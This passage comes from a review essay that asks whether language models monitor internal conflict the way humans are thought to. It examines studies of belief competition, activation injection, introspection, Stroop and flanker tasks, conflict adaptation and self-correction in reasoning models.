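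The measure seems to capture more than the visible text. The difference between the two answers' dominance predicted the final answer in 90 percent of cases, compared with about 73 percent for both the logit lens and a count of how often each answer appeared in the reasoning. The measure also depends on how the prompt uses the false answer. In Llama, the true answer's median lead was 0.49 when the prompt only mentioned the false answer in passing ("New York is a city") and 0.21 when the prompt presented it as true. When a model did not adopt the false answer, that answer had still been strongly represented during the reasoning in 64 percent of cases. These results are good evidence of competition, the first of the five conditions.

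### The conflict score

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define the conflict at one position as

$$c = \phi_1 \cdot \phi_2 \cdot \bigl(1 - |\phi_1 - \phi_2|\bigr).$$

If "Paris" has a $\phi$ of 0.6 and "New York" has 0.5, the conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. With values of 0.9 and 0.1, the conflict is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018, one-fifteenth as large.

The product $\phi_1\phi_2$ is the energy from the 2001 simulations with a weight of −1, and the last factor lowers the score when the answers are unequally active. Because it includes the product, the score distinguishes two strong answers from two weak ones, which entropy does not. The score meets Berlyne's requirement that conflict be greatest when the answers are equally active, but only partly meets the requirement that conflict grow with activation. It rises when both answers get stronger together, but if "New York" stays at 0.1 while "Paris"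 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it drops from 0.03 to 0.018, whereas energy would rise from 0.05 to 0.09. The third requirement, that conflict grow with the number of answers, doesn't apply to a formula for two answers, though one could add up the scores of all pairs.

The score for a whole answer is $c$ averaged over all positions in the reasoning, so a short, intense conflict in a long text can score lower than a mild one that lasts throughout. Two answers can also each have a $\phi$ of 0.5 without sharing a layer, if one replaces the other halfway through the network.

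### Conflict and following instructions

In the main test, Llama answered 300 questions under two instructions. One was to trust its own knowledge over the user's when the two conflicted, and the other was to treat the user's input as authoritative. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then compared cases in the lowest third of conflict scores with those in the highest third. They later repeated the test with Qwen3 4B. The table gives the percentage of answers that adopted the false suggestion.

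| Model | Instruction | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trust the user | 39 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trust your own knowledge | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Trust the user | 28 | 41 |
| Qwen3 4B | Trust your own knowledge | 35 | 30 |

In both models, answers followed the instruction more often when conflict was high. For Llama, the effect of conflict differed between the two instructions (logistic regression, p = 0.039). Since the thirds could contain different questions under each instruction, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 147 questions that fell into the same third under both. The difference became larger (p = 0.003).

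The evidence is still fairly thin. Each group has 100 answers, so the fall from 11 to 7 percent is only four answers, and most of the support comes from the other instruction. The Qwen results point the same way but have no significance test. At low conflict, Qwen even adopted the false answer more often when told to trust its own knowledge.

The other model and the other task could not be used for this test. Gemma always adopted the user's answer when told to trust the user, so there was no variation to explain. The second task was to identify what a pronoun refers to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen." The two candidates are often related in meaning, so the score could be high because the model represents them similarly, even if it has no difficulty choosing between them.

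The causation could also run in the opposite direction, with following the instruction raising the conflict score. A model that follows the instruction to trust the user might write that it remembers Paris but will defer and answer New York. A model that ignores the instruction might write only about Paris. The first text involves both answers, so it probably gets a higher score. Under the other instruction, a model that complies by rejecting the user's claim has a reason to discuss both cities, while one that accepts the claim may mention only New York.

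### Raising the conflict artificially

To test whether internal conflict affects a model's answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took questions that Llama had originally answered correctly and found the position in each piece of reasoning where both answers were most strongly represented together. They then reran the model on the same written reasoning, adding the two hidden states from that position at every position up to the final answer and rescaling each vector to its original length. This flipped the final answer in 10.3 percent of cases when the model was told to trust the user, which favoured the flip, but in only 1.4 percent when it was told to trust its own knowledge.

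The researchers argue that steering alone cannot explain this difference because the injection was the same under both instructions. In their view, Llama tracks the conflict and relies more on the instruction when conflict rises.

But the same push can have different effects from different starting points. Suppose "Paris" scores 4 points higher than "New York" when the model is told to trust its own knowledge and 1 point higher when it is told to trust the user, and the injection cuts both leads by half a point. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities then raises the probability of "New York" from 1.8 to 2.9 percent in the first case and from 27 to 38 percent in the second. These leads are invented, but they show that the same injection can raise the probability by about 1 percentage point in one case and 11 in the other even if nothing in the model measures conflict.

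Some evidence suggests that the starting points differed. Across all answers, the true answer's median lead in Llama's belief dominance was 0.26 when the model was told to trust itself and 0.12 when it was told to trust the user. Injecting *both* answers may also help the weaker one. When "Paris" is already ahead, adding some of each answer and rescaling the result reduces its lead.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found this kind of behaviour when they combined prompts with changes to a model's activations. The two influences added up in log-odds, which correspond to the lead in this example. Because the curve from log-odds to probability is S-shaped, a small push had its largest effect near the point where the model switches between behaviours. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates the same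 problem in memory research, where two influences that add up in the strength of a memory can appear to interact when researchers measure the probability of recall. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* likewise notes that some interactions disappear on a different scale.

In the main test, adoption of the false answer rose under one instruction and fell under the other. The model's closeness to switching answers can explain this result, but a change of scale can't. When conflict is high, the two answers are nearly level, so the instruction can determine which one the model gives. The instruction makes little difference when conflict is low, because one answer is usually far ahead.

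For example, suppose each instruction adds 2 points to the answer it favours. In the low-conflict group, "Paris" leads by 4 points in seven out of ten questions and "New York" leads by 4 in the other three. The average probability of "New York" is 38 percent under the instruction to trust the user and 27 percent under the other instruction. In the high-conflict group, the two answers start with equal scores, and the probabilities are 88 and 12 percent. As in the experiment, higher conflict goes with more adoption of the user's answer under the instruction to trust the user and less under the other, even though this model only adds up scores.

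This simpler explanation seems at least as likely as monitoring, since it needs only mechanisms that every language model has. The first control should compare questions in which "Paris" has the same lead under both instructions. If the injection still flips far more answers under the instruction to trust the user, how close the model already was to switching does not explain the difference.

A second control would compare two injections that shorten the lead by the same amount. One would strengthen both answers and raise the conflict score, while the other would weaken "Paris" and lower the conflict score. The instruction should matter more after the first injection if Llama monitors conflict, but the two injections should have the same effect if it only adds up scores. Injecting random noise would also be useful. In the group's separate steering experiment, noise flipped 4.6 percent of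 answers, so disturbance alone may account for part of the 10.3 percent.

Even with these controls, the injection would not fully test dependence, the fifth condition, because it changes the strength of the answers themselves.

### Predicting internal states

A model could monitor conflict without being able to describe it. But if a model could report its internal states accurately, some process in it would have to read those states, and a process might read conflict in the same way. Researchers have studied such reports by adapting neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

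In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. The label depended on where the model's activations for that sentence fell along a chosen direction. The models learned to predict the labels of new sentences, especially when the direction separated moral from immoral behaviour. They did much worse than a classifier with full access to the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

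Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the same method for belief dominance. They divided the scores into low, medium and high, gave a model 30 questions with their labels, and had it predict the labels of other questions. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Llama was right 54 percent of the time for the false answer's dominance and 46 percent for the true answer's. Gemma was right 42 and 48 percent of the time, respectively. On 356 questions where the two models' scores diverged, each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's.

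These labels came from earlier runs in which the models reasoned about the questions. In the prediction task, the models gave a label immediately, so the states that defined the original labels came from a different run. At best, the models could predict how they tend to process that kind of question.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the task requires detecting a conflict. They trained linear probes on the vectors for just two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The probes had no access to the rest of the prompt, so they could not detect a conflict. They still reached 50 to 57 percent accuracy, as accurate as the models or more so. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up simple properties such as how common a name is.

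(The probes learned from far more than 30 examples, so they show that the names contain enough information, and not that the models use it in the same way.)

The comparison between models is harder to dismiss because both receive the same text. But a name can be familiar to one model and obscure to another, and each may more easily learn labels that follow its own familiarity with names. A model could then predict its own labels better than another model does without inspecting its internal states.

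Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a hidden state carrying the false answer while leaving the question unchanged. Gemma then predicted "high" for that answer 47 percent of the time, up from 17 percent. Across both models, injecting the competing answer shifted the predicted label by an average of 0.52 points in the expected direction on the 1-to-3 scale, compared with 0.09 for an unrelated concept. The predictions therefore depend on the content of the hidden states. However, the researchers selected the injected state with the same measure that defined the labels. They also acknowledge that ordinary downstream computation could derive the label from the injected content, without a separate process that represents the model's own state.

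Singh and colleagues raised a similar problem with the original neurofeedback study. When they shuffled the moral labels before using them to find a direction, the direction no longer matched anything obvious in the text. Llama 3.1 8B then predicted the labels barely better than if it had always chosen the more common one. This suggests the models had mostly learned to sort sentences by their meaning.

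### Controlling activations from feedback

A model that could deliberately change its own activations would show more than one that only predicts labels. Ji-An and colleagues asked models to write a sentence that would earn a particular label, and the models' activations moved in the direction that matched it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can do this by imitating the examples, writing something kind if the sentences with that label are kind. Ji-An and colleagues had also found an effect, though a smaller one, when they supplied the sentence themselves. But even then, the activations could reflect a kind sentence the model was planning to write.

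Aoki and colleagues told four models to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the models received a score from 0 to 100 based on their activations, which they had to maximise without knowing what it measured. For example, one version of the score rewarded activations that a probe classified as positive, and another rewarded activations it classified as negative. Opposite versions led to significantly different results in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests, but the effects were small and varied between models and topics. In the sentiment experiments, activations became more positive over time under both versions, and also when the scores were random.

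In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) separated skill at the task from access to one's own activations by scoring one model's sentences on another model's activations. When Gemma 4 31B wrote sentences scored on its own activations, it moved the score by 24 points on a scale of roughly 100. It moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so the result required no special access to its own activations. With a fixed sentence, seven of ten models showed no control, and the other three separated their high and low scores by at most about 2 points.

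That small effect is interesting because the text could not have produced it, but it is little evidence for or against conflict monitoring. In the theory of the anterior cingulate cortex, conflict strengthens control automatically, without anyone having to raise or lower the activity of a particular brain region on request. A model could respond to conflict in the same automatic way even if it failed every neurofeedback test.

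### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can also inject a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything. Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), and they sometimes reported an injection and named the concept. This shows a causal link from an internal state to a report, but Lindsey cautions that injection is unlike anything that happens in training or ordinary use.

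The wording of the question matters a great deal in these experiments. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into earlier text, removed it, and then asked the model about it. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability after an injection rose to 39.9 percent, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points. So a model can carry usable information about an injection even when that information barely affects its answer to a plain question. The researchers don't claim that the model monitors its own thinking in any stronger sense.

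Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect the injection itself or only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B often classified these trials as injections too. Given a choice between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, it performed near chance. A general sensitivity to irregularity would explain this pattern.

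*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports more favourable results. The study changed hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and concluded that, before answering, models process information about an internal state and regulate whether to express it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broad overview, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

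None of these experiments asked a model to report conflict. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked about the strength of each answer separately, and the injection studies usually add a single concept. A closer test would inject either two incompatible answers to a question or two compatible ones, such as a city and its country. It would then ask the model whether its candidate answers disagree. If the model could distinguish the two cases when the injected states were equally strong and equally unusual, neither how unusual the states were nor the strength of a single answer would explain its reports.

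## Stroop tasks and adjustment after conflict in AI models

A Stroop task, unlike the prompt about the capital of France, has a clear right answer, so researchers can treat reading the word instead of naming its colour as a failure of control. They can also present two conflicting items in a row and check whether a model does better on the second, as people do.

### Interference in text and images

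*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published data from people. Its Stroop task replaces the ink colour with a written colour label, and the model has to name the label and ignore the word. The models were right on 92.6 percent of congruent trials, where the word and label match, but only 55.5 percent of incongruent ones, where they differ. People's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. Most of the models' errors on incongruent trials came from answering with the word itself, which they did on 37.6 percent of those trials, compared with 4.2 percent for people.

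The gap between models and people was much smaller for larger models. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. The other 45 models are smaller, so the overall average mostly describes small models. The estimate for the larger models is rough because there are only nine of them, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 3 points less interference than in people to 14 points more. Hou and colleagues also didn't test people on the text version, which has no time pressure.

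Flanker results are harder to interpret. When de Langis and colleagues gave their letter task to six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the models were almost always right on congruent strings but right on only about 40 to 60 percent of incongruent ones, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent. The models may have failed to ignore the neighbouring letters, or they may have failed to work out which letter was in the middle, which would not be a problem of control. The neighbours did have some influence, because the models gave even correct answers a lower probability on incongruent strings. De Langis's *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), a later version of the study, concludes that reasoning models often don't fully compensate for weak attentional control.

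Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so they can do the Stroop task with real colours. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 of them on 4,410 problems, including colour words, flankers and photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Average accuracy fell from 85.2 percent on congruent problems to 56.7 percent on incongruent ones. In harder versions that add a second conflict, it fell from 63.4 to 29.7 percent.

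Results also depended on model size. On the ordinary Stroop and flanker problems, the larger models did about equally well on congruent and incongruent problems. On the harder versions, small models guessed, while larger ones scored above chance on congruent problems and below chance on incongruent ones. A model that scores below chance must be processing the distractor well enough to be misled by it.

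In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that the distraction depends on the word's meaning. They tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP picked the right ink colour for only about 20 percent of incongruent images, but for about 78 percent when they scrambled the letters into a nonword, so it could evidently detect the colours.

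The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink colour on 31 percent of incongruent images when the prompt told it to ignore the word, and on 60 percent when a shorter prompt didn't mention the word. Across other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent. A low score on a Stroop task can therefore result from a model misinterpreting the instructions.

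Interference can also remain when the answer is right. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning, for example by defining "doctor" as "forest", and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but "hospital" is the familiar associate. A neutral prompt defines a word with no strong link to either answer, such as "class", as "forest" and asks the same question about it. The lead of the right answer is

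$$S = \log P(\text{forest}) - \log P(\text{hospital}),$$

and interference is the amount by which $S$ is lower for "doctor" than for the neutral words. In a small Gemma model, $S$ was 16.64 on average for neutral words and 8.03 for "doctor", so the interference was 8.61. "Forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", and a test that only counted correct answers would have missed the effect.

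Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71, though smaller than in this example. For most kinds of redefinition, it increased with the strength of the model's ordinary preference for the familiar answer, which resembles the effect of practice in people. But when a word was redefined as its opposite, such as "small" as "big", the strength of the preference made no clear difference.

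Wang then tried to undo the interference in five small models using these opposites. Copying the activations for three words from the neutral prompt (the word being defined, its new meaning and the word in the question) restored 92 to 106 percent of the lost lead. When the activation for the new meaning came from an unrelated item, the familiar answer still lost support, but the right answer lost even more. The model therefore has to keep the new meaning available as well as suppress the familiar answer.

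### Long lists of colour words

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) tested whether models can keep naming colours over a long list. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of one to forty words and asked for either the words or their colours. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026. According to its press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly in incongruent lists of five words, 57 percent in lists of ten and 15 percent in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24 percent at forty. When lists mixed congruent and incongruent words, accuracy on the incongruent ones dropped to nearly zero.

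(Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives 1 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for Claude at forty words. These lower figures may come from the mixed lists.)

The models named the colours of rows of Xs almost perfectly, so losing track of the position in a long list would not explain the collapse. Patel told Dolan that models also tend to solve the task perfectly when they write and run code, but Patel regards this as avoiding the test. A product that can run code may therefore succeed where the underlying model fails.

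According to the press release, results were similar for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and there seem to be no published long-list results for models released in 2026. Because interference shrank so much with model size in the other studies, the older results are weak evidence of how current models perform.

The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, attributes the collapse partly to "a failure to up-regulate control adaptively under rising interference". In the 2001 simulations, a run of incongruent trials strengthens colour naming, so a system with an effective conflict monitor should cope better as the list goes on. The results are evidence against effective adjustment in these models, though a weak adjustment could still be present and outweighed by something else about long lists.

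A model's earlier answers could contribute to its errors, since they stay in the text it works from. Once it has read a word instead of naming its colour, it may follow that example and read later words too. Lists that mix congruent and incongruent words could be especially hard because the correct answer to a congruent word is the same for reading and colour naming, so it doesn't reinforce the instruction to name the colour.

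### Competition without a monitor

Interference doesn't require a monitor, and psychologists have models of human performance that do without one. Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, review one in which two processes supply evidence for a response and the evidence is simply added together:

$$X(t) = \mu t + a(t) + \text{noise}.$$

The first term is the relevant information, such as the ink colour, which builds up steadily. The second is the distractor's contribution, which grows quickly and then fades. It is positive on congruent trials and negative on incongruent ones. The person responds correctly if $X$ reaches an upper limit first, and incorrectly if it reaches a lower limit first. Incongruent trials are slower and less accurate because the distractor pushes $X$ towards the lower limit, so the model produces these effects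 without any part that measures conflict.

The same reasoning applies to a language model's scores. In an invented example with only two possible colours, suppose the instruction to name the ink adds 3 points to the ink colour, and the habit of reading adds 2 points to the word. If the word is RED and the ink is red, "red" leads by 5 points and has a probability of 99 percent. If the ink is blue, "blue" leads by only 1 point and has a probability of 73 percent. Now suppose a larger model follows instructions better, so the instruction adds 6 points. On the incongruent trial, "blue" then leads by 4 points and has a probability of 98 percent. Addition alone can therefore produce both interference and its decline with model size.

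Wang, Li and colleagues argue that humanlike cognitive control emerges in large models even though their designers built in no control module. The results suggest that larger models have better control. But the study compares different models with fixed weights, while conflict monitoring concerns how a single system changes its control in response to conflict. To test for that, researchers need to examine what happens after a conflict.

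### The sequential effect in people

The feedback loop in the 2001 theory explains why Gratton, Coles and Donchin found less flanker interference right after an incongruent trial. But learning and memory can produce the same pattern in at least two ways.

One alternative explanation is repetition. In a flanker task with the displays HHH, SSS, SHS and HSH, people respond faster when the same display appears twice in a row. Exact repetitions can occur only when a congruent trial follows a congruent one or an incongruent trial follows an incongruent one, so they make interference look larger after congruent trials and smaller after incongruent ones. *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0* (Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Mayr and others found no sequential effect once they removed exact repetitions. Partial repetitions can also distort the results, because people respond slowly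 when some features of a display repeat and others change.

The other explanation is that people learn which words and colours go together. In a Stroop task with four colours, researchers often make half the trials congruent. RED then appears in red half the time and in each of the other colours only a sixth of the time, so the word helps to predict the answer. *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds* (Schmidt and Weissman, 2014) explains that the advantage of this prediction is larger just after another common pairing, which is also a congruent trial. Leaving out repetitions, as Kerns and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem.

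Two research groups that controlled for both repetition and learned pairings found no sequential effect. Duthoo and colleagues objected that 75 percent of the trials in these experiments were incongruent, which may have kept control high throughout. In their own Stroop task, they paired each of six colour words equally often with its own colour and with one other colour. No word or colour appeared on two trials in a row. Among 24 students, interference was 121 milliseconds after congruent trials and 99 after incongruent ones.

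Their flanker results were less consistent. The first group showed no sequential effect, but in a second group of 24 people, interference fell from 44 to 24 milliseconds. In a version where the flankers appeared a quarter of a second before the target, it fell from 104 to 67 milliseconds.

In Schmidt and Weissman's experiment, each trial briefly showed distractor arrows and then a target arrow pointing in the same direction (congruent) or the opposite direction (incongruent). Horizontal and vertical arrows alternated, so nothing repeated from one trial to the next, and each distractor was equally likely to come before either target. Interference was 84 milliseconds after congruent trials and 64 after incongruent ones. This result is more convincing because Schmidt is a leading critic of conflict adaptation. Schmidt and Weissman also note that many earlier studies with similar controls had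 found no such effect.

The sequential effect in people is therefore probably real, but smaller and less dependable than early studies suggested. It also has possible explanations other than conflict monitoring. People may expect the next trial to resemble the last one, or they may find conflict unpleasant and concentrate more in response. *Is conflict adaptation an illusion?* (Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche, 2015) introduced 17 articles on the dispute and concluded that the question was still open.

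### A second word after a first conflict

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the sequential effect in 13 open-weight models. Each image contains two colour words, either side by side or one above the other, and the model must name the two ink colours in order. Hu used the same six colours as Duthoo and colleagues, and the two words in an image share no colour, in either ink or meaning. Each arrangement has 120 images in which a congruent word comes before an incongruent one, and 360 in which both are incongruent. Another 150 images have a congruent second word.

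Hu measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct colour of the second word. In 12 of the 13 models, this probability was higher for an incongruent second word when the first word had also been incongruent. If each model were equally likely to go either way, at least 12 would show this effect only about 0.2 percent of the time. However, the models come from just four families, so they are not independent tests.

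Qwen2.5 VL 72B was the exception and showed the opposite pattern. Hu suspects that the task was too easy for it, since it was right every time. That is possible, but the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family was also right every time and showed the usual effect.

The experiment avoids two problems that complicate research on people. Nothing repeats between the two words. The model also can't learn during the experiment which words and colours go together, because its weights don't change from one image to the next.

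But the main comparison covers only incongruent second words. The 2001 theory also predicts that a congruent word helps less after a conflict, because the system pays less attention to the meaning of words. If the first conflict improved the answer to any second word, Hu's comparison would give the same result. A full test needs to compare the size of the interference after each kind of first word.

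Hu also points out that a first conflict may help a model understand the task. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" is correct whether the task is to read the word or to name the ink. If RED is in blue ink, the answer "blue" is correct only for naming the ink. The model's first answer is part of the text it uses to answer for the second word, so after an incongruent word it has an example of the right rule. The model could do better by following this example, even if it had no internal signal of conflict.

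This explanation is hard to dismiss, even though Hu's instructions clearly told models to name the ink and not to read the words, because Teker and colleagues found that wording alone can make the difference between failure and near-perfect accuracy. It also has an advantage over conflict monitoring because it could help explain the long-list results. Under this explanation, a correct answer to an incongruent word would improve the next answer, and a mistake would make it worse.

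### Removing the conflict-related features

Hu also examined the internal features of one model, InternVL 3.5 4B, with transcoders. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders and describe the computations of a feed-forward block as a sum of features. These were trained on Qwen3 4B, the language model on which InternVL is built. Further training changed the language model's weights when InternVL was made, so the features may not fit InternVL perfectly.

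To find features related to conflict, Hu measured how active each feature was in images with two incongruent words and subtracted its activity in images with a congruent word followed by an incongruent one. Hu then grouped features that tended to be active together. One group, in layers 24 and 25, was more active when both words were incongruent. Setting these features to zero caused many more errors when the second word was incongruent but had little effect when it was congruent.

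| | Errors after a congruent word | Errors after an incongruent word | Difference | Ratio | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features intact | 17.5% | 2.5% | 15.0 points | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Features removed | 59.2% | 20.8% | 38.4 points | 2.8 | 5.5 |

(The odds of an error are its probability divided by the probability of a correct answer. The last three columns are calculated from Hu's error rates.)

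The features help the model name colours when the word conflicts with the colour. But if they were the conflict monitor, removing them should abolish the sequential effect, just as damage to the anterior cingulate cortex should weaken it in people. Errors would then be equally common after congruent and incongruent first words, so the difference would be 0 and both ratios would be 1.

None of the three measures comes close to that. When the features are removed, the difference more than doubles, while the ratio falls from 7 to 2.8. Removing them therefore strengthens the sequential effect by the first measure and weakens it by the second. The ratio of odds is more informative here because models turn scores into probabilities. Removing the features multiplies the odds of an error by about seven after a congruent word and about ten after an incongruent one. If the features only added a fixed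 amount to the score of the ink colour, these two numbers would be the same.

We would expect the larger increase after an incongruent word if the features contributed to adjustment after conflict. But the original error rate of 2.5 percent was only nine errors in 360 images, and thirteen errors would have removed the difference. Most of the effect seems to be a general loss of support for naming the ink color.

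The errors after a congruent first word support the same interpretation. Removing the features raised these errors from 17.5 to 59.2 percent. A congruent word causes little conflict, so removing a monitor that only adjusts control for the next word should have little effect. The rise could be explained by a monitor that also responds to the second word and strengthens control immediately. A simpler explanation is that the features belong to the process that carries out the instruction, like the colour-naming unit in the 2001 Stroop network.

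Hu's way of selecting features can't distinguish features that monitor conflict from features that strengthen control after a conflict or represent a better understanding of the task. Images with two incongruent words contain more conflict in total, so a monitor should be more active over the whole image, but so should the other two kinds of feature. A monitor should be less active during the second word alone, as the anterior cingulate cortex was in the experiment by Kerns and colleagues.

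Some evidence also suggests that the features have a broader function. They are active in many different contexts, and Hu found no clear description of what they represent. Without them, the model sometimes wrote "ink" instead of the second colour, a mistake it had never made before. "Ink" is a word from the instructions, so removing the features may have made the model worse at identifying what kind of answer to give. The small effect on congruent words doesn't show that the features are specific to conflict, because a model can get those words right by reading them. Removing the same number of randomly chosen, equally active features from the same layers would be a useful comparison.

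### A cleaner test of adjustment

An experiment could separate the effect of conflict from that of a better understanding of the task by changing only the first word. This word could be RED, TABLE or BLUE, always in red ink, so that the correct answer is always "red". The second word could be GREEN in yellow ink. When the first word is RED, the answer "red" fits both reading the word and naming the ink. When it is TABLE or BLUE, the answer shows that the task is to name the ink, but only BLUE suggests a competing colour.

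If the model names the second colour equally well after TABLE and BLUE, and less well after RED, a clearer task explains the improvement. If it does best after BLUE, conflict may have contributed. However, BLUE could still make the rule slightly clearer than TABLE does, because a model that reads colour words and names the ink of all other words would correctly answer "red" to TABLE but get BLUE wrong. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing instructions that produce high accuracy and showing a few solved examples before the test. The experiment should also include congruent second words, to check that conflict reduces interference and doesn't just improve every answer.

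The test of internal features also needs a different selection method. Researchers could use a separate set of single-word images to find features whose activity rises as the model's probabilities for the word and the ink colour get closer. They could then remove these features only until the model gives its first answer, always supply the correct first answer, and leave the processing of the second word unchanged. If the features are part of a conflict monitor, the benefit of BLUE over TABLE should disappear, while accuracy after TABLE should hardly change. Activating the features artificially after TABLE should make the model better at ignoring the second word, even though no conflict has occurred.

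## Self-correction in reasoning models

The models in Hu's experiment named a second colour better after a first conflict, but nothing they wrote suggested that they had registered the conflict. Reasoning models, by contrast, often write "wait" partway through a solution, return to an earlier step or answer (researchers call this backtracking) and sometimes replace it. This looks more like conflict monitoring than any other ordinary behaviour of language models.

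*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers to reasoning problems by reviewing them without outside feedback. The models of the time struggled, and their results sometimes got worse. This can easily happen if a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the model changes ten at random, it spoils about seven right answers and fixes at most about three wrong ones.

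Developers then began to train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions that end in the right answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without this training only occasionally reflect on their work, and that doing so seldom helps. Reinforcement learning makes reflection much more frequent and apparently more effective. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) traces the popular idea that these models have "aha moments" to a report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The report highlighted passages in which the model wrote "wait" and re-evaluated its solution.

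This training rewards checking only as part of a solution that reaches the right answer. A "wait" becomes more likely when the model goes on to correct a mistake, but also when it merely confirms an answer that was already right. Training could therefore produce a habit of checking that has little to do with errors.

Some of the ability to self-correct exists before models are trained in long reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into the written reasoning of open models and let them continue. Even models without that training corrected errors, sometimes openly and sometimes without mentioning them. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because an inserted error may be one the model would never make itself, and so easier to correct than a mistake that comes from the model's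 own misunderstanding.

### How often a recheck corrects anything

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each model, marked every place where the reasoning reached a candidate answer, and compared each candidate with the one before it. The answer stayed the same, whether right or wrong, in over 90 percent of comparisons. For most models, a wrong answer became right in fewer than 2 percent of comparisons. The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another or from a right answer to a wrong one.

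The final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidates, so the models corrected more answers than they made worse. They used 17 to 48 percent of their tokens to achieve this gain.

The 2 percent figure understates how well the models correct errors, because first answers that are already right need no correction. For example, if 80 of 100 first answers are right and 83 are right at the end, the model has corrected at least 3 of its 20 errors, or 15 percent, which is still low for the amount of checking it does.

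*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three 32-billion-parameter models, on science and general knowledge as well as mathematics. Between 84 and 89 percent of the solutions contained only one distinct answer, but the models stated that answer about five to nine times on average before stopping.

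Counting how often a model writes "wait" combines different activities. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer through the reasoning and found that it often jumps at some point. The paper distinguishes a "wait" before the jump, which usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, from one after it, which usually introduces a double-check. Long and colleagues similarly distinguished rethinking a strategy from rechecking a result. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40 to 58 percent of all reflective steps, and about 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

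Rethinking does not reliably improve a model's answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained Qwen and Llama models of at most 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and examined over a million solutions from different stages of training. About 6.3 percent contained a change of strategy, and these were usually less accurate than the others. But a model may change strategy because its first attempt is failing, which happens most on problems it would get wrong anyway. The models were also weak reasoners, and training had raised their mathematics scores by only 4 to 8 points.

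Models can sometimes fix errors that remain after self-correction. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), prompting for richer reflection corrected 69.3 percent of the cases in which a model's self-correction had failed. The model's answer was already wrong in all of these cases, so the figure doesn't measure the prompt's overall effect, which would also include any right answers it made wrong.

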